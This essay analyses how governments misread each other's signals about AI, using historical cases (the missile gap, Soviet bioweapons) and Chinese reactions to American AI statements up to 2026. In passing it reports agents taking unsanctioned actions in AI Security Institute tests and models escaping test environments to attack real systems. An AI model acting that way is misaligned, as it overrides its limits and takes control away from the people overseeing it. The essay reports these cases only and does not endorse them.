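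The risk of helping someone cheat on the tests or break into a network justifies only part of the government's silence. Without adding to that risk, the government could say which agency does the testing, how long it takes and whether a company can appeal. Its silence about the test questions is therefore weak evidence of anything, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for withholding the procedure. A foreign government would need to know that procedure before deciding whether to accept American test results.

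## Why are signals misread, and in which direction?

Officials often weigh evidence badly, unlike the receivers in the calculations so far, who are assumed to weigh it sensibly even when they distrust the sender. Officials' mistakes tend to follow patterns, and it is often possible to predict the direction of a mistake from what the receiver already believes and what it can observe.

It is better to define a misreading as a conclusion that the evidence available at the time did not support, whether or not it later turned out to be true. By this definition, a receiver can be wrong without having misread a signal. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), compares Winston Churchill with Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Each man fitted every new Nazi action into a theory he already held. Churchill's theory was right, but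 he handled the evidence much as Chamberlain did.

### Seeing what one expects

Jervis's first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already have, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those theories. He cites an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to people, with some cards in the wrong colour, such as black diamonds. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they correctly identified one, they spotted the others much faster.

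Receivers of a signal are likely to change their opinions too little. After 1871, for example, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck mainly wanted to keep Europe as it was. But for at least ten years most European statesmen still believed he was planning aggression, because his manoeuvres to preserve peace resembled his earlier ones to prepare for war.

Jervis thinks this habit can be rational. A scientist who dropped a good theory at the first conflicting result would make little progress, and someone who has reason to think a state is aggressive also has reason to suspect its proposals. But he argues that people are more often too closed to new information than too open to it.

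A receiver may fail to recognise an unfamiliar danger because it lacks the concept, thinks the concept describes nothing real, or accepts the concept but doubts that it applies this time. Jervis expects a missing concept to be the hardest of these to correct and doubt about a particular case to be the easiest. British and French leaders in the 1930s, for example, knew that a leader like Napoleon was possible but doubted that Hitler was one.

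Many officials probably know what loss of control over AI means but regard it as science fiction. When a foreign government warns about it, these officials are likely to attribute the warning to a familiar motive, such as gaining an advantage.

### Who changes their mind?

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and to give up 98% of its enriched uranium. These concessions would be painful for a government that wanted a bomb soon, so in theory they should have reassured everyone at least a little.

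In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) report two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. People who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the costly signal pushed people's views further apart. Kertzer and colleagues see this as a sign of motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's general outlook and dismiss evidence that does not.

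A widening gap does not by itself prove bias, however. Suppose three people put the chance that Iran is sincere at 10%, 50% and 90%. All three think concessions like these are three times as likely from a sincere government as from an insincere one. By Bayes' rule, they should move to 25%, 75% and about 96%. The gap between the first two grows from 40 points to 50, although everyone has reasoned in the same way. The first person would be biased if they judged the concessions hardly more likely from a sincere government than from an insincere one, simply because they disliked the conclusion.

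A government that makes a sacrifice to signal its intentions should expect to persuade mainly people who were already half convinced. If the United States opened an AI laboratory to foreign inspectors, the hardliners it most wanted to reassure might be the last to respond.

### Faces and numbers

Officials can be as stubborn as the public. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, never revised his view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, even after Mikhail Gorbachev had conceded a great deal. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, includes his case. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union as relations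 collapsed, and Reagan's second term.

Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. They noticed an opponent's tone of voice, mannerisms and mood, and they treated private assurances as evidence even though the opponent lost nothing by giving them. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev were critical in changing his mind. George W. Bush said after meeting Vladimir Putin that he had looked him in the eye and seen his soul. Yarhi-Milo gives this example in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, where she calls the method "highly biased".

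Intelligence agencies counted weapons instead. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff calculated from the pace of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces and then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

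Leaders and agencies are therefore likely to make different mistakes, and they may not correct each other. A leader will put too much weight on a recent meeting or a shocking event, while an agency will infer intentions from whatever it is equipped to count. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled that he had to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than he did, because Carter had met Brezhnev and he had not.

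Yarhi-Milo did not try to determine which of her observers were right, since that would require knowing what Hitler or the Soviet leaders intended. Her observers were all officials of Western democracies, because the archives of other states were too limited. But there is some evidence that vivid events matter in China too. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 Chinese academic articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. The most cited and most downloaded article was about AlphaGo and what it might mean for military decisions.

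### Mistaking a quarrel for a plan

Foreign observers easily forget that people within a government disagree and do not tell one another everything. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis describes a common tendency to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are. An observer who makes this mistake will see a strategy in what was an accident, a compromise or one ministry acting alone.

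*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* says that analysts often reduce China's AI policy to a top-down master plan, and that many Americans have then called for a "whole-of-nation" effort of their own. Similarly, when the White House published two reports on AI in 2016, many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States intended to turn its AI plans into a national strategy. China released its own national plan the following July.

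Messages are also misread when only some of the people involved know the background. Jervis takes an example from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941 Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage, the danger that most concerned his command. Washington also wrongly believed that he had received the intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a surprise attack. Rival governments have even more room for misunderstanding than two parts of the same army.

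Secrecy about AI makes misunderstandings more likely. Suppose a Chinese diplomat asks an American counterpart how the secret framework for testing AI models works. The American may not know, and the diplomat may report back that Washington is hiding something.

Senders often fail to notice that their signals can be misread. Jervis expects people who have spent a long time on a plan to assume that their message about it will be clear to everyone else, because they themselves already know what to look for. For example, the American agencies behind the two differently worded encryption warnings of December 2026 may have thought it obvious how the statements fitted together.

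### Words meant for voters

Politicians often mention a foreign rival to win an argument at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". He was arguing about American regulation, so an official in Beijing who took his words as a message to China would overestimate how much of American policy was about China.

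Americans can make the same mistake about Chinese statements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also quotes Xi Jinping's order at a study session in October 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. His immediate audience was other Chinese leaders, but Americans who want a faster AI programme can easily quote the order as proof of a challenge to the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could help to create one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

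Analysts can also misread a government by ignoring everything its politicians say to voters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with senior officials in the Biden administration. The officials voiced concern about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but said that "every move, every risk was calculated" to stop China from getting ahead. An analyst in Beijing who had dismissed the administration's public remarks about China as electioneering would have missed what mattered most to it. Private conversations, budgets and enforcement are better evidence of a government's priorities than the audience for a speech.

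### Advice that would help the adviser

A receiver has reason to be suspicious of advice when the sender would benefit from its being followed. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons on both sides, keeping the terms the same but changing who was said to have proposed it. When told the plan came from Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% when told it came from unnamed analysts and 44% when told it came from Gorbachev.

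*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) applies this kind of suspicion to AI. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that warnings have failed to produce cooperation because defining the risk has become a form of competition. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as essential partners in controlling it, while Europe's emphasis on ethics suits its experience as a regulator. Dong applies the same argument to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance, and to companies, which tend to promote the safety methods they are best at.

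Xiao, another Tsinghua researcher, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to see even defensive or precautionary measures as strategic moves.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI danger is real. It expects the sender to give a warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not, because a warning might slow the receiver down in either case. The warning should raise the receiver's belief only to about 36%. If the sender had nothing to gain and would give a warning only 20% of the time when the danger was not real, the same warning would raise the belief to about 63%.

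The sender's motive justifies a small response to the warning, but the warning is evidence that the danger is invented only if the sender is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. People who suspect a trick can easily overlook this and end up less worried than if nobody had warned them.

### The missile gap

The Americans, by contrast, believed too much of what Nikita Khrushchev said about his missiles. He compared producing them to making sausages, and in November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say such things when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev answered that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

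In a national estimate of August 1958, American intelligence had already judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Nobody had seen such a force. The analysts worked from what Soviet industry could produce and from their belief that Moscow would want a large force quickly. Sputnik had shown the public that Soviet rockets were powerful, but not how many there were. Estimates also varied with the interests of those who made them. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's own missiles, tended to give the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones.

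President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. His U-2 spy planes had not found the missiles, although they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. Because he stayed silent, the public argument was left to others, including John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. Analysts lowered it to between 10 and 25 that September after seeing satellite photographs, but the true number was four.

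The episode involved several of these errors. Analysts inferred the Soviet Union's plans from its factories, and assumed what they feared where they lacked evidence. Khrushchev also misjudged his audience, and his boasts gave American politicians a reason to build more weapons.

It is harder to say how much of the American build-up Khrushchev caused. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The White House disowned the remark, and in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. Desmond Ball's history *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes the eventual force of 1,000 Minutemen largely to bargaining between the administration, the Air Force and Congress. Mistaken beliefs about Soviet missiles helped to start the build-up, but it continued for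 domestic political reasons after those beliefs had changed.

### The biological weapons that America gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The country did so over the next few years, and turned much of its main laboratory at Fort Detrick over to cancer research. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons, but at about the same time its leaders approved a large new programme to develop them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

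The usual explanation is that Moscow thought Nixon was lying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed a word of Nixon's announcement. But Alibek was a student when the leadership made its decision, so his memoir is good evidence of what people inside the programme later told one another, and much weaker evidence of why it began.

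Moscow had grounds for doubt. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to convince the Soviet Union of a secret American biological weapons programme that did not exist. If he was right, Soviet leaders received contradictory signals from the same government. In 1975 a Senate committee also revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. A Soviet official who suspected Americans of hiding something would therefore have been right, although the toxin did not amount to an arsenal.

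Nixon also gave up less than it seemed when he renounced biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a nuclear power, and worried that poorer countries might copy them. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon thought that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". A state that gives up a weapon it does not want provides little evidence about its other intentions.

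Historians also offer explanations for the Soviet programme that do not depend on Moscow disbelieving Nixon. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives an important role to Soviet scientists, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of political interference in genetics. Ovchinnikov and his allies persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which brought money to their field. The Soviet military had also worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and had laboratories to protect. The convention provided for no inspections, so cheating carried little risk. If Moscow did believe Nixon, it could also hope to be the only superpower with such weapons.

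The Soviet Union would have expanded its programme whether it feared a secret American one or wanted a monopoly, so the expansion cannot show which explanation is right. Later events provide slightly better evidence. In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation, and what he saw convinced him that the American programme had ended. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that said the opposite. By then at least, some of them were driven more by a need for an American programme to exist than by a belief that it did. The leaders of 1971 may have thought differently, and most of the documents that could show their views remain secret. Disbelief probably helped the Soviet programme's supporters, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause of the expansion.

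### What carries over to AI

The two cases ended differently partly because missiles are much easier to count than germs. Satellites settled the missile question about four years after Sputnik. Western governments did not understand the scale of Biopreparat until 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

Intelligence agencies can count advanced chips and photograph data centres, much as they do with missiles. If they behave like the agencies Yarhi-Milo studied, they will infer a rival's plans from those numbers. That would lead them to underestimate a country that has fewer chips but better methods, and to see a military threat in data centres that mainly serve advertisers and office workers. Better training methods and unreleased models are more like biological weapons, because satellites can't photograph them and evidence of them usually comes from a leak,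 a defector or the company's own announcement.

Boasts about AI are also harder to interpret because companies are involved. Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had, but the US government may not know exactly what an American laboratory can do until the laboratory reports it. A company that advertises a new model is usually addressing customers and investors, even if a foreign intelligence agency interprets the advertisement differently.

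AI systems can act without anyone intending it, which is a source of confusion that neither historical case had. Xiao warns that when trust is low, a malfunctioning system could look like a coordinated attack. If one of the agents that took unsanctioned action in the AI Security Institute's tests had targeted a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that a British government body had attacked it by accident.

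Training may make security officials more likely to assume the worst. Jervis describes an experiment in which Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures to police students. Advanced students saw more violence in them than beginners did. Jervis points out that this does not make the advanced students wrong, since experience may have taught them to notice real threats. But if a government sends its warnings about AI through intelligence channels, the first people to read them will probably be among the most suspicious in the receiving government.

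### Misreading or justified distrust?

Much of what looks like misreading may be an accurate reading of mixed motives. The Biden officials did want to stay ahead of China, and Nixon did give up weapons he considered useless. A government can sincerely fear an AI disaster and also hope that its warning will slow a competitor, so a receiver who notices only the self-interest is still partly right. Dong therefore advises policymakers to pursue their own agenda while also understanding the genuine concerns behind other people's.

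Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, emphasises how hard it is to identify misperceptions and show their effects. Historians need to know what the sender intended, what the receiver could have known and what the receiver would have done if it had read the signal correctly. For AI, most of the relevant records will stay secret for decades.

An experiment could get an answer sooner. Yarhi-Milo notes that if people learn as Bayes' rule prescribes, those who start with the same beliefs and the same uncertainty should respond to new information in the same way. A researcher could therefore recruit current or former officials and measure what they believe about an AI danger and about a foreign government. The researcher could then show them all the same warning, randomly varying who issued it and whether following it would help or hurt the sender.

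Suppose officials initially see a 30% chance that the danger is real, as in the earlier example. If they distrust the sender's motives, their estimate should rise to roughly 36% when the warning would help the sender, and to roughly 63% when it would hurt the sender, for example by forcing its own companies to delay a product. If their estimate stays near 36% in both cases, they distrust the sender whatever its motive. If it falls below 30%, they are treating the warning as evidence against the danger, and they should be able to point to past warnings that the sender invented.

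A government's record might justify even a general distrust of it. Soviet officials deceived by American double agents, for example, had good reason to doubt the next American statement. Researchers would therefore need to combine the experiment with a count of how often the sender's earlier warnings had proved true. Distrust is justified if it matches this record, which means it should fall as the record improves.

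Governments can learn about each other's motives without an experiment if the sceptical receiver of a signal says in advance what evidence would change its mind. If the sender provides that evidence and the receiver then asks for something else, the receiver's original objection was probably not its real one. If the sender could safely provide the evidence but refuses, the receiver's suspicion looks more reasonable.

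Each kind of error is likeliest under particular conditions:

| Cause | Error it predicts | When it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing beliefs** | The receiver's opinion moves too little | The evidence is ambiguous, and the receiver is confident or thinks the danger is fictional |
| **Vivid or familiar indicators** | Leaders rely too much on impressions, and agencies on counts | A leader has just met a counterpart, or an agency can count chips but cannot see models |
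| **Seeing one actor** | An accident or a quarrel looks like a plan | Several agencies or companies speak, and only some know the background |
| **Words meant for voters** | An argument at home looks like a threat abroad | An election or a fight over regulation is under way, and private contacts are few |
| **Suspecting a hidden motive** | A true warning looks like a trick | The advice would slow the receiver and help the sender, and the receiver cannot check the evidence |

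## How has China read American statements about AI?

Chinese officials and scholars have reacted to American news about AI for ten years, so their record is a good place to look for these errors. It is harder to establish what they did because of the news. The Chinese government rarely explains why it adopts a policy, and a Chinese plan that follows an American report may be a response to it or may already have been in preparation. Dates help, because work that began before a signal cannot be a response to it. Details that could only have come from the American source also help, because they show that the plan drew on it.

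### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game that began in China more than 2,000 years ago. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player, in all three games, and the authorities blocked live coverage in China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that year that the match against Lee had been a kind of Sputnik moment.

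The American government sent its own signal in October 2016, when the Obama White House published two reports on AI. One discussed policy, and the other set seven priorities for public research, including long-term investment, safety, ethics, shared data and training. The second report showed that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. Nine months later China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

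Cade Metz of The New York Times wrote in 2018 that the Chinese plan was remarkably similar to the White House reports. Elsa Kania, an expert on the Chinese military, told him that the American reports seemed to have prompted it.

The similarities between the American and Chinese plans don't prove much, because almost any panel of AI experts in 2016 would have recommended more basic research, shared data, technical standards, trained staff and attention to ethics. The distinctive parts of the Chinese plan are better evidence of where it came from, and they suggest a Chinese origin. The plan organises research around five directions: learning from big data, combining different media, pooling the intelligence of crowds, joining human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. These match the "AI 2.0" programme that the computer scientist Pan Yunhe led at the Chinese Academy of Engineering,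 and his team was already at work when the White House published its documents. The plan's industry targets and its call for civilian and military researchers to share technology also take little from the American documents. The State Council had put AI on a list of priorities for the internet economy in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The American signals may still have affected how quickly China's leaders approved the plan and how ambitious they made it. Kania's view is plausible on timing, though only the drafters' papers could confirm it. It is weak on the plan's content, because China carried on even though there was less of an American strategy to match by the time its own was ready. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2017, did little to build on Obama's reports for two years.

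### A London laboratory and the American state

Xiao found that after AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. They assumed that the Pentagon could do whatever the company could, or soon would be able to.

The evidence at the time did not suggest that Washington could make Google help the armed forces. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But a Chinese officer could easily assume that Washington had such power, because Beijing expects its own technology companies to help its military, a policy it calls military-civil fusion.

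The assumption has since become more accurate. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025 and won its Pentagon award that July. A Chinese analyst who kept the 2016 researchers' view would have been better prepared for 2025 than one who trusted the pledge, though these events don't show that the researchers were right about the company at the time.

It is unclear how much the view affected Chinese military policy. Xiao's evidence comes from what researchers wrote, and researchers who want money for military AI have good reason to describe a foreign threat. The commanders who allocate that money may have had other reasons for spending it, and their budgets are secret.

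### ChatGPT and two fears at once

ChatGPT was a commercial product, but OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, shortly after two signals from the American government. In September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In October, the administration had banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese official who tried ChatGPT that winter could see it as an example of the lead Sullivan had in mind.

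Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the chatbot's success caused two kinds of anxiety in China. China feared losing ground to the United States in technology and strategy, which was a reason to speed up AI development. It also feared for its ideology and the security of the regime, and had a reason to tighten control, because a foreign chatbot might tell Chinese users things the Communist Party did not want them to read.

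In February 2023 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies not to offer access to ChatGPT, and in March the search company Baidu presented a rival called Ernie Bot. In April the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that would have required everything a chatbot generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final rules, published in July, required only effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public. They kept the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values".

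Baidu had been developing language models since 2019, but ChatGPT almost certainly affected when it launched a chatbot. The link between ChatGPT and Chinese regulation is weaker, because China had approved rules on AI-generated text, images and video on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. The regulator was already moving to control AI-generated content, and ChatGPT made that more urgent.

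China's Ministry of State Security continued to use ChatGPT as an example. Cai reported in the South China Morning Post, apparently in late 2023, that the ministry had named it in a warning that AI might "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape". The ministry listed data leaks, cyber attacks, manipulated data, and effects on the economy and the armed forces.

Zeng describes the episode as part of a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. China's efforts contributed to the success of DeepSeek, whose models were enough to alarm the United States in early 2025 without a warning or threat from any government.

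### A "Manhattan Project" on paper

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made general AI the subject of its top annual recommendation. It urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to race to AI that matched or surpassed people at every mental task. This looks like the kind of signal that should provoke China to pursue the same goal. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such a project would invite hostile countermeasures from China.

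China's visible response was mild. Beijing usually answers the commission's reports by saying that its members are prejudiced against China, and it seems to have made no more specific official reply to the proposal. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that disorderly competition over AI could become a "grey rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He may have been referring to the American proposal, but he could equally have meant export controls or the general mood.

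China's main AI policy in 2025 was the "AI Plus" initiative of August. David Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, explained the reasoning in June 2026, when he told a World Economic Forum panel that China's advantage lay in its many factories and uses for AI and had never been in building the largest model.

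This does not prove that the proposal had no effect, because a secret Chinese project to build general AI would leave the same public record. But Beijing had little reason to respond to the proposal. The commission cannot spend money, and Congress did not fund the programme. A careful reader in Beijing would have waited to see whether the White House took up the idea. The White House borrowed the comparison a year later, when an executive order of November 2025 described a programme called the Genesis Mission as comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. But the order was about using AI for scientific research and did not mention a race to general AI.

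Participants in a Chinese government effort compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it concerned chips rather than AI. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the effort, then about six years old, had led engineers in Shenzhen to build a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which makes the most advanced chips. Asia Times dates the American ban on selling such machines to China to 2019. The causal link here is strong, because a country that can no longer buy a machine has an obvious reason to build one. China was responding to the ban, and its effort began before the commission made its proposal.

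### An invitation to talk

In July 2026 Reuters reported that the American and Chinese governments were planning an official dialogue on AI, the first of Trump's presidency. Trump confirmed the plan two days later. In the same announcement, he said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win", so he presented AI both as a shared danger to manage with China and as the key to supremacy.

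Chinese commentators mostly responded to the talk of winning. According to Asia Times, state media and columnists argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, said in a commentary that American "panic makes sense" now that Chinese models could compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It argued that Washington no longer expected to eliminate China as a competitor and was trying to preserve its advantage for as long as possible. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, thought Trump wanted both a success before the November elections and global rules that would keep other countries behind.

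Washington's wish to talk is weak evidence that it was panicking. The commentators had a point, since a leader whose rival is catching up can gain by agreeing limits before it loses the lead, but a government afraid of accidents would make the same offer. The Biden administration had also held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, when the American lead was clearer. The quality of the new Chinese models was much better evidence than the wish to talk that the gap had narrowed.

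There is no sign that this reading changed Chinese policy. Chinese officials were already discussing distillation with the Americans that month, so they did not treat the invitation as a reason to stay away. Global Times was writing for readers at home, who may enjoy hearing that the United States is worried, so its commentary is a poor guide to Beijing's negotiating position.

### The warnings of September 2026

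The most alarming American statements about AI came from people in the industry, without White House backing. On 8 September 2026 Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The same day another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, announced that he was resigning because "neither company is acting responsibly". Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* reproduces the coverage, which also noted that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government for rules to slow development. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for companies to pace the development of frontier AI.

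Global Times gave Chinese readers a fair account of this on 10 September. Its headline mentioned a "doomsday warning", but it told readers that the researchers were not describing an imminent threat. But the Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that the Chinese government rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) also describes Beijing as dismissing the American calls.

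Beijing had reasons to be sceptical of the American warnings, especially those from company heads. Coxon gave up his job, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt, although he could still be wrong. The company heads gave up nothing when they called for a slower pace. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September, and an editorial in the Shanghai business daily Yicai (2026) pointed out that both companies had just asked everyone to slow down. It also noted that the Chinese company Alibaba was pushing ahead with its own models and chips. The warnings did not visibly slow the industry in either country, whatever their effect on Chinese opinion.

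On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned and the warnings began, American security agencies sent a different signal by issuing their distillation advisory. An official in Beijing who read both together could have concluded that Americans wanted to stop China from catching up, first by cutting off its access to their models and then by persuading it to slow down. But the people behind the two messages had different aims. Trump's post about guardrails that month made clear that he had not adopted the researchers' cause.

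If American companies had slowed down on their own, China would have gained time to catch up, so it would have had little reason to object. Beijing's rejection makes more sense if it expected to be asked next to slow down too, or to accept international rules that would lock in the countries' relative positions. Chinese officials could have made that prediction about American motives without thinking AI was safe.

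Beijing agreed with much of the American assessment of AI's risks but rejected the proposed response. On 1 September, a week before the American warnings, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China gave reporters a list of five AI risks. CCTV News's *Five main AI security risks and challenges* (2026) reports that the second was "extreme loss of control". Wang cited recent cases in which models had escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. Xinhua's *Strengthen awareness of risk, ensure safety and control* (2026) had also reported Xi's call in July for AI to remain under human control.

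The fifth risk Wang named was American "technological hegemony". Wang accused unnamed countries of using export controls to break up supply chains and of producing false test reports to smear other countries' models. The second accusation closely fits CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, though Wang did not mention them. If Wang meant those tests, the regulator was treating a technical report as propaganda, even though Chinese engineers could rerun some of the tests.

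### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in China Cyberspace, a journal run by the Cyberspace Administration. His ministry is responsible for intelligence and the secret police. Caixin's *State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance* (2026) gives the essay's title as "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for AI, Promote the Healthy and Orderly Development of AI". Foreign newspapers treated the essay as Beijing's answer to the Americans.

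Chen opens by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers. He then sets out Xi's guidance on AI, which in Cowhig's translation makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He tells readers to use the state's power to mobilise resources nationwide and to rely on Chinese technology. These passages don't suggest that the government is preparing to slow AI development.

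The six risks follow, and JRJ's *AI development brings six major risks and challenges* (2026) prints them in Chinese:

1. **Political security.** Chen writes that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026. He fears that hostile forces will use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and threaten the political system.
2. **Cyber attack.** AI is making it faster to find software flaws and build weapons from them. Chen names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks, and sees a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure.
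3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign agencies can use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users give data away by putting it into foreign products. Chen adds that outsiders can take remote control of popular open-source agents.
4. **Monopoly.** Certain countries use blacklists, export controls, technical standards and closed software to hold others back in the name of national security.
5. **Social order.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions could worsen prejudice and make it unclear who is responsible, while the law struggles to keep up.
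6. **War.** Chen says AI is moving from a supporting part to a key one on the battlefield, and gives the American and Israeli war with Iran as his example.

American researchers would recognise the second of Chen's six risks and parts of the fifth, but the list omits their main fear, that an AI system might act against the wishes of everyone, including its makers. Chen warns instead that people may use AI against China. The closest of his risks to the American fear is the remote takeover of agents, and there the danger is a human intruder.

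| American concern | Chen's six risks | Other Chinese officials, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds and exploits software flaws | Included, with two American models named | Wang says AI has overturned the usual approach to cyber security |
| Rules and safeguards lag behind AI | Included as a problem of governing society | Xi calls for timely improvements to measures against loss of control |
| Models escape their developers' control | Left out | Wang lists it, and the regulator's new framework calls it a core risk |
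| AI could destroy humanity | Left out | The Party journal Qiushi raises the possibility in November |
| Companies should slow down | Left out | Beijing dismisses the American calls |

Chen's job explains much of what he chose to include. A spy chief looks for enemies, and no foreign agency is behind a model that misbehaves by itself. The day after his essay appeared, the regulator whose journal had printed it released new guidance on AI governance. Alexander Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the guidance named "loss of control" as a core risk. A foreign government would have had to read both documents to learn that Beijing was not ignoring this risk and to see how much the security ministry blames on foreigners.

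The essay was probably not a reply to the September warnings. It appeared five days after the first of them, which is very little time for a minister to write a long article and clear it for an official journal. *Head of Chinese intelligence warns of AI risks* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian account apparently based on Bloomberg's reporting, notes that there was no sign of coordinated timing with the American executives' calls. Chen also seems to write for the regulator each autumn. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) describes an article he published in one of the regulator's magazines in September 2025. Both articles came out around China's annual cyber security week, when one would expect him to publish something.

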